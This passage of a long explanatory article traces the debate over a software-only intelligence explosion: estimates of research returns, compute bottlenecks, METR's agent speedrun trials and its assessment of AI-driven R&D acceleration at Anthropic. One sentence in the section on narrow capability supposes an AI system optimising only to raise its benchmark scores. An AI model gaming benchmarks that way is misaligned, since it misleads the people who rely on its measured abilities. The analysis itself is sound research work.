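Scher's and Ho's ranges are 80% intervals, most of the others are 95% intervals, and the range for Gundlach's team reflects only a 25% change in the difference between the slopes.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The two lowest figures measure progress in predicting text with the data held fixed. The higher ones mostly use benchmarks, where scores also rise when the data improves or developers train for the test. No estimate from public data fully captures gains from training after the pretraining phase, because companies publish little about how much compute that training uses. Ho's tenfold figure includes an allowance for these gains. One study he cites found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some benchmarks by as much as would be expected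 from about ten times the training compute.

Both methods of estimating software progress have problems. One tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time, often using only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Epoch's 2024 study did this and assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that the companies with the most compute may also have had the best software. If so, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

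Replacing the usual threefold estimate with tenfold would roughly double r if nothing else changed, because it raises the rate from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year. That would about offset halving r for scale-dependence. But Eth and Davidson had already raised r to allow for gains after pretraining, so applying the whole correction to their estimate would count some of the same progress twice. After weighing both effects, Ho thought a software explosion less likely than he had before, mainly because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, within the 10–40% Davidson had given for nearly the same event.

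## November 2025: new estimates of returns, and the call for experiments

Through most of 2025, the argument over r relied on estimates from 2024 that did not cover language models. In November, Ho and Whitfill published an estimate for language models that was higher than their estimates for two other kinds of AI. In the same article, they argued that the data and the equation behind all these estimates, including their own, were too weak to settle the dispute, and that researchers should run experiments instead.

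### Counting papers, or counting staff and chips

Ho and Whitfill first applied the 2024 Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, is entirely above 1.

The data on research input came from the academic literature. Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, because more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of unique authors, as in the 2024 work. The difference could matter, since r changes if the numbers of papers and authors grow at different rates. Neither measure directly counts the people who train models at AI companies.

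Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's own growth after late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software improved about threefold. They weighted compute at two thirds and labour at one third, their estimate of each input's share of the research budget. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

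For language models, r is well above 1 when measured by publications and just below 1 when measured by a leading company's staff and chips.

Both methods estimate what happens when the whole research input grows, but on a fixed stock of chips only the labour can grow. An appendix gives the correction for this when σ is 1, which divides r by three if labour has a weight of one third. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and the company-based figure becomes 0.32. An explosion would need an uncorrected r above 3, which only the very top of the language-model interval reaches. Replacing threefold software progress with Ho's later estimate of tenfold raises the company-based figure to 2.0 before the correction, but only to 0.67 after it.

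This correction matters as much as any of the estimates, but it is uncertain. The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget and could be between 59% and 75%, which would put the divisor between 2.4 and 4. If Davidson was right that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, the correction should be smaller.

### Why Ho and Whitfill distrust their own figures

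Any count of researchers has to draw boundaries, but ideas cross them. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out, but including all of computer vision would add a lot of work that never helped a language model. The company-based method has a similar gap, because OpenAI draws on academic research.

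Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. However, Ho and Whitfill mention that an academic idea may be of little use to a company if nobody knows whether it works at the largest scale, which is a reason not to include academic staff and compute in full.

The output data are no better, because they give only an average rate of software progress for each field. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume that the rate was constant, even though reasoning models may have sped it up. Their method also can't determine λ and β separately. Some of the published values of λ are above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one.

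The equation has problems that better data would not fix. Economists developed it for economies in which research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion research input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, and it treats a smarter AI system as equivalent to some unknown number of ordinary ones.

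### The experiments they propose

One proposed experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers would control the algorithms and datasets that go into each model, which they can't do when comparing published results, and measure how much each contributes to performance. If data accounted for most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill might think an explosion less likely. They add that an explosion could still happen if AI systems can filter data, write new problems and build training environments. Patel and Han's 2026 comparison of old and new training recipes is an experiment of this kind, but it could not show whether AI systems can keep improving data on a fixed stock of chips.

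A second proposed experiment would address the dispute over compute by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each achieves. Random assignment matters because companies may give the most chips to their best researchers, which would make compute look more productive than it is. If researchers with small budgets achieved nearly as much as the others, that would support Forethought, while a collapse in their progress would support the sceptics.

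The substitution formula shows how much compute budgets would have to differ for an experiment to distinguish between values of σ. A researcher with a tenth of the usual compute has the same ratio of labour to chips as a workforce ten times larger on the original chips. With equal weights on labour and compute, the formula predicts that this researcher would work at 32% of the normal pace if σ is 1, and at 24% if σ is about 0.7. That difference would be easy to miss in a noisy trial. At a hundredth of the compute, the predictions are 10% and 4%, which are easier to tell apart. The AI safety researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland polled guessed 60% of the normal pace for a tenth of the compute. Equal weights cannot produce that figure at any σ, so if the guess is right, compute matters less than most of the models assume.

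Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. An experiment can test this by varying the size of the run and measuring whether a new method keeps its advantage. If methods carry over easily, compute would be less of a bottleneck, because researchers could search for them in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran tests of this type on very small models. A test at the scale that matters most would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few organisations have.

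For the same reason, Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle everything. They also suggest checking whether past software advances came mostly from the organisations with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they worked.

### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Despite these warnings, Chan and colleagues used the new estimates in a September 2026 paper to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if nothing else slowed it. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, Eth, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

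They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

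4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At ten times today's pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Solving the equation without rounding up also puts this speed-up at month 17, but it puts infinite software at month 19. Infinite software is impossible, so the formula must fail soon after the tenfold speed-up, if not before.

The table changes λ and leaves everything else alone.

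| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.9 | 53% | 9 months |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.21 | 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.01 | 1 | 100% | never |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 145% | never |

The last row divides λ by three, following Ho and Whitfill's appendix. Nine doublings then take about 23 years. Chan and colleagues explain in a note that they mean r to cover growth in labour alone, which makes it lower than an r for all inputs, but they use uncorrected estimates in their calculation. They say the calculation ignores compute bottlenecks, but correcting the estimates changes the result from an explosion to a fizzle.

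The other inputs matter less, but they still change the timing. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 and avoids a λ above 1, but it delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 32. Starting from the threefold yearly progress in Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimate, instead of a doubling every 4.5 months, delays it to 29 months. Chan and colleagues don't include a jump in speed when AI takes over the research. If software immediately improved eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the tenfold speed-up would take about two months.

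Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that the limited data available are evidence against a software explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis where labour cannot replace experiments. But they think nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

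They cite the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules for dividing compute as examples of such extrapolation. The choice is awkward because Kaplan's team went wrong partly by relying on small models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report, among other things, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

### Where research compute goes

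Some of that information is already roughly known. Denain and Wu's figures show that only a small share of research compute goes into final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Josh You's estimate that this share was 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and similar proportions that Morrison and colleagues found for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Cunningham and colleagues count the rest as experimental, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model.

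If a company uses nine times as much compute on other work as on its final runs, it could in principle run 900 tests, each 1% of the size of those runs. Someone on Forethought's side can argue that many of these tests could be cut, since better researchers might get the same information from far fewer. A sceptic can answer that companies under commercial pressure would not use so much compute on experiments unless they needed them. The shares are compatible with both views because they don't show how much progress companies would have lost by buying less compute.

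They do affect the weight on compute, and therefore the size of Ho and Whitfill's correction. OpenAI reportedly spent $4 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. If 90% of the compute spending counts as experimental, compute's share of the research budget rises to about 84%, and an explosion at σ = 1 would need an r above 6. Both figures are probably too high, because the salary total leaves out pay in shares and some of the 90% went to producing synthetic data or models that OpenAI never released. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is closer to Ho and Whitfill's weights.

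Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the compute that companies use to run AI researchers. This is a serious gap for the fixed-hardware case, where running AI researchers competes with other uses of the same compute.

### Apples within reach

AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, already improve some algorithms without human help. Their results do not fit the usual equation well, because it treats an artificial researcher as a copy of a human one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an alternative in which possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent can reach only those below a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

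h·e^(−mx−ny) + (1−h)·e^(−mx)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and m and n are the rates at which each finds apples.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. At some budget, an agent and a team of people would each pick 29% of the apples. Doubling that budget would add only one percentage point for the agent but about 20 for the people. So even if one agent matches a certain amount of human work, two agents may not match twice as much.

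In this model, each new generation of agents produces a burst of progress that soon runs out, and then people go back to finding improvements at their old rate. The evidence Cunningham and Shetty collected fits the model reasonably well. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. Around 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by 11%, but he did not consider them novel research.

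Agents can still start a self-sustaining loop if the improvements they find enable the next generation to find harder ones. There must be enough improvements near the limit of what the agents can now find that each gain in ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation. If there are too few, the gains shrink with every generation.

This is another reason to be cautious about the historical values of r, which reflect how quickly people found improvements that were within human reach. Once agents are better than any human researcher, the loop depends on how many improvements are beyond human reach, and we can't learn that from the history of human research. Cunningham and Shetty assume that progress depends only on thinking, and leave experiment compute out of their model. But they suggest that agents will find it hard to improve pretraining, because checking whether a change works at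 scale is slow and expensive.

### Agents and people in the same contest

In July 2026, METR (2026), the research organisation where Cunningham and Shetty work, compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The chips never change, so every gain comes from software. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

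The contest resembles the fixed-hardware scenario on a small scale, except that contributors can rent as much compute for testing as they like. Two of the most prolific, with 25 records between them, told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They estimated that six of the records took an average of 24 hours of work each. If the rest took as long, and their time was worth METR's assumed $150 an hour, compute made up less than a tenth of the cost. If compute's weight in research is that low, keeping compute fixed would hardly lower r. But a test in this contest takes minutes on a few chips, and the weight could be much higher for research on the largest models.

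Small-scale research can also produce methods that work at large scale. A speedrun contributor developed Muon, a training procedure that cut the record by 21%, and developers have since used it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

METR estimated from the interviews that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which implies a β near zero and an r far above 1. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earlier history supports that doubt, because a 1% improvement cost about $200 before 2025, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques. The $2,500 estimate also leaves out the outside research that inspired some of the records.

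METR then gave agents based on six different models up to $10,000 each, five days and 32 chips to improve on a record set in March 2026. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. Agents based on two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real improvements, and their apparent gains came from random variation in training times. The best two, based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the record by about 1.5% and 1%, with horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of human work. If it actually costs people $1,000 to improve the record by 1%, both horizons drop below $200, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to about $14,400 and $9,400.

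As the apple-picking model predicts, most agents progressed quickly and then levelled off. They mainly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, though few were novel. The starting record already included some improvements by AI, which may have made the agents look weaker than they are. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

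Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to the chips and little reason to economise. It expects that cheaper experiments would have saved money but not helped the agents get much further. At this scale, the agents seem to have been limited more by a lack of good ideas than by compute.

METR's method adds the cost of running the agent to the cost of its experiments, so it cannot measure how far one could replace the other. In earlier runs with only eight chips, METR's informal impression was that agents waited longer for results and seemed slightly less ambitious. To estimate σ, researchers would have to vary the number of chips and the amount of thinking separately while keeping the same model and starting record. The speedrun would be a cheap place to try this, at about $10,000 a run, but it could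 not show whether the answer also holds near the frontier.

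## 2026: is the loop already strong enough?

Until about 2025, nobody could measure how much improvements in AI systems speed up AI research, because AI did so little of it. Forecasters instead estimated r from the work of human researchers and made assumptions about what would happen after full automation. By 2026, staff at AI companies were using AI for much of their work, so it was possible to see how much more research they could do with each more capable model. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used this partial automation to estimate that the feedback loop had a little over half the strength it would need to sustain acceleration.

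### Three links that multiply

In their model, better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort improves the software. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

Total research effort, R, combines human staff, AI researchers and experiment compute. With R in place of research labour, the law of motion is

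dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

Suppose software efficiency, A, rises by 1% while the staff and the chips stay the same. AI capability rises by y%. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by x%, so R rises by xy%. The pace of improvement, dA/dt, therefore changes by (1−β) + λxy percent. The percentage growth rate of software rises only if this is more than 1, so λxy has to be larger than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

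r × x × y > 1

In the simple model of full automation, improving software by 1% has the same effect as adding 1% more researchers. This assumption sets xy to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1, as in the earlier debate. With partial automation, xy can be well below 1, and companies could in principle measure it.

### The calibration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so x is roughly the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort.

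They set r to 1 because software efficiency had been growing as fast as the research inputs. Software efficiency had been tripling every year, according to Epoch's 2024 estimate, and so had the number of staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips. Because the two inputs grew equally fast, the weight given to each does not affect r.

They set y to 6.5 based on the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. This estimate assumes that better software raises capability exactly as more compute does, which would be wrong if past improvements depended on scale.

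The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be above about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%, the loop would be strong enough.

For the actual value of x, Cunningham and colleagues had only a rough guide. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives

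x = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

The loop's strength, r × x × y, is then 0.56. It would be 1 if the same 16 points had made research about 12 times as productive.

In a July 2026 note for METR, their employer, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered x the most uncertain link in the loop and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How easily the answer changes

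According to The Decoder, the fourfold figure is the median self-reported estimate from a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. They were estimating the gain from Mythos Preview, a more powerful model than those on general sale, and Anthropic thinks their estimate is somewhat too high. The calibration pairs it with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was 20 points above the starting model, x falls to 0.07.

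Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Technical workers in a survey by METR (2026) put their own improvement at 1.4 to 2 times. In an experiment METR (2026) described in February, AI had no statistically significant effect on the speed of newly recruited programmers. METR thinks the true effect may be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI.

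The amount of code engineers produce does not show how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as before coding agents, but says this overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what an eightfold rise implies. If every unit of progress needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and the other work used to take half of people's time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would therefore mean either that AI sped up the other work too or that much of the extra code is worth less.

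Research effort, R, also grows proportionally less than staff productivity, because it includes experiment compute, which does not increase when programmers work faster. If labour has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, quadrupling labour raises R by only about 60%. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the effect on research will be smaller than the effect on human tasks, but their 9% figure does not account for this.

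When Cunningham and colleagues estimated r, they did not count AI inference for internal coding as a research input, because no company has published how much it spends on it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for such inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If this inference made up 10% of research spending and kept growing at that rate, research inputs would be growing almost twice as fast as the calibration assumes. Unless software also improved faster, r would drop to 0.58.

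Two other changes put the loop above the threshold. The fourfold gain gives an average value of x over 16 points, but x probably rose over that period, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If x started at zero and rose steadily, it ended at twice its average. And if software improves tenfold a year, as Ho judged, instead of threefold, r is 2.1.

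| Change to the calibration | r | x | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 1 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a weight of one third | 1 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| AI inference is 10% of spending and grows 100-fold every six months | 0.58 | 0.087 | 0.32 |
| x rose steadily from zero | 1 | 0.173 at the end | 1.13 |
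| Software improves tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.18 |

The last row is a real possibility. By Epoch's figures, the best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year. With y at 6.5, that requires effective compute to grow tenfold a year. If the compute used in training runs has kept growing 4.5-fold a year, software contributed the remaining factor of 2.2, and the loop's strength is only about 0.4. But if that compute has hardly grown since 2024, software contributed almost all of the tenfold growth, and the loop is already above the threshold. Companies have published very little about the training compute of their recent models, so the calibration cannot distinguish between the two cases.

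### A second route to x

Cunningham and colleagues also show how to estimate x from spending. A company that divides its research budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to what that input adds. If S is the share it spends on running AI researchers, then 1% more AI researchers raises research effort by S%. A more capable AI researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Writing γ (gamma) for the value of one ECI point relative to extra researchers,

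x = γS

A 2023 study of how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Each point is then equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers.

With r and y as before, the loop reaches the threshold only if γS is above 0.15. At the higher value of γ, running AI researchers would have to use about half of all research spending, and at the lower value slightly more than all of it, which is impossible. No company has published this share. OpenAI's coding inference grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less of the company's research compute, but its present share could be anything from a tiny fraction to 100%.

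If S is 10%, the loop is between five and ten times too weak. The technology writer Ramez Naam reached the same figure in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. He expects very rapid AI progress but no explosion soon. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main reasons. By OpenAI's own data, AI could automate only short stretches of research. Diminishing returns should make each gain in capability produce a smaller speed-up, and continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had sped up.

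S may understate the value of AI researchers because the spending method assumes companies have already adjusted their budgets to what AI can do. That is probably far from true for an input whose use grows 100-fold in six months, and a company still learning how to use AI researchers may spend too little on them.

### Acceleration that runs down

Experiment compute affects r × x × y through x. If experiment compute is scarce, x falls as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

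Under the substitution formula from Davidson's note, a loop that began with a strength of 1.2 would fall below the threshold once AI labour had slightly more than doubled. This assumes equal weights on labour and compute, and the manufacturing value of 0.7 for σ. If better software also made experiments need less compute, as Davidson expects, x would fall more slowly or not at all.

Other shortages weaken the loop in the same way. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose research directions, which would make people the scarce input. Agents may also run out of improvements they can find, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. Too little data or training compute would instead lower y, because better algorithms would then improve capability less.

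Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of software than others, which could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by 45%. Another tenfold gain saves only a further 4.5% of the original total. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

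Acceleration may also be narrow. AI research benefits from skill at problems where a program can check the answer, such as making a training run faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so software could improve ever faster while systems made slow progress in fields where feedback is scarce.

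In their model, broad capability accelerates only if the loop is strong enough to make up for any weakening in the link between better software and broad skills. If 1% better software raises the pace of software improvement by 1.2%, narrow capability accelerates, but broad capability accelerates only if the same 1% weakens that link by less than 0.2%. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a similar point in words, questioning the common inference that AI systems will soon surpass people at everything once they automate AI research. Narrow progress could still spill over into broad skills. An AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

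The calibration also leaves out a second loop, in which better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. The strengths of the two loops add together, so their total could exceed the threshold even if the first loop alone falls short. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because agents in METR's speedrun experiment made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

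### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Public data at the time gave some support to Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated. In the spring, Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing ECI trend.

In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential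 RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. All of these figures are Anthropic's own measurements.

The first detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

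METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

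This does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold. The condition r × x × y > 1 describes what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, but at Anthropic both were growing. When outside inputs grow at a steady rate, a loop of strength p, below 1, eventually multiplies the growth rate of capability by 1/(1−p), and growth then continues at that higher rate. A loop with half the necessary strength would double the growth rate, and one with Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 would multiply it by 2.3.

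Read that way, METR's 1.9 implies a strength of about 0.47, or 0.42 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 implies strengths of 0.23 to 0.67. If Naam means the same thing by strength, his loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by at most 25%. METR's central estimate would then contradict his number but be consistent with his conclusion. But one year of faster growth cannot show that the pace has settled, because a loop already above the threshold would also look like a modest acceleration at first.

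METR had two reasons to think its figure might be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so the result could reflect the narrow kind of acceleration. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that finding.

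In informal polls from the same period, Anthropic employees reported much larger gains. They said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, that doubling would put x above the threshold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Even if the answers were accurate, the company was moving only about twice as fast, so something other than staff productivity must have been limiting its speed.

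Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what METR had seen. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

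### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would replace the guesses in their calibration. Most would have to come from AI companies.

| Data | What it would determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast software improves, and so the top half of r |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of human research input, part of the bottom half of r |
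| Spending on experiment compute, by field and over time | Growth of that input, and how far it limits research |
| Spending on inference for research | Growth of AI research input in r, and the share S in x = γS |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A second way to measure the bottom half of r |
| New studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute | γ |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | x, directly |
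| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | x, directly |
| Interviews with staff about where AI is weak | Which research tasks hold x down |
| Trials that vary research labour and experiment compute | σ, and so how quickly x falls |
| Software efficiency measured at several scales | y for software, separately from y for compute |
| ECI scores and compute for models after 2024 | Whether y is changing |

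The trials of labour and compute would be expensive, so a company could use AI labour in place of people, or instead survey its managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and recommended larger samples and more precise answer options.

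Companies have commercial reasons to refuse some of these requests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the redactions on the grounds that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map. He promised a report with the company's own analysis. But several items in the table are aggregate figures, such as the share of research spending that goes to inference, and would reveal little about how a company trains its models. With that share and the training compute of recent models, outsiders could estimate r and x from data instead of assuming r and inferring x from a staff survey.

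## October 2026: more capable AI researchers against cheaper ones

Most of the models so far measure research labour with a single number, so enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance institute GovAI objects that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and finds it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a better one.

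He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction but leave the strength of each link to be estimated from company data. Tadepalli derives these strengths from a model of research tasks, which takes more assumptions but lets him use historical data. He concludes that capability is probably growing fast enough for a software-only explosion, while efficiency is growing at almost exactly the minimum rate needed.

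### Research as a set of tasks

The model adapts one that the economists Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built for automation in the whole economy, and it replaces capital with compute. AI research consists of many tasks, and σ now measures how well extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the rest.

A fixed number of people, L, can do any task, while AI can do only a share α of them. A fixed stock of chips runs the AI systems and supplies labour worth X human researchers. If people and AI systems work where they add most, total research output is

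R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L+X). Above that point, output is simply L + X. Better efficiency raises X, and better capability raises α.

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L). The table shows its results for a company with 100 human researchers, who would produce 100 units of research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 people | Worth 9,000 | Worth 90,000 | Unlimited |
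|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,260 | 9,170 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 84,100 | 1,000,000 |

In the top row, greater efficiency alone makes AI labour 100 times as plentiful but raises output by only 11%, because 100 people still have to do half of the tasks.

In the column for 900 AI workers, greater capability alone raises output only up to a point. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% nearly triples output, but increasing it from 90% to 99% adds nothing. At 90%, the company can already spread its 1,000 workers, human and AI, evenly over all the tasks, and being able to assign AI to more tasks does not give it more workers.

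### Why both have to grow fast enough

Because ideas get harder to find, research output has to keep rising just to maintain the pace of progress. That output is limited both by AI labour and by the amount of work that only people can do. If either limit rises too slowly, it eventually determines the pace, however quickly the other rises.

Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far quadruples AI labour but raises the human limit by only 41%. The pace of research eventually rises by 41% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. The result is the same if the human limit quadruples and AI labour grows by 41%. If both quadruple, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. These figures ignore duplicated work.

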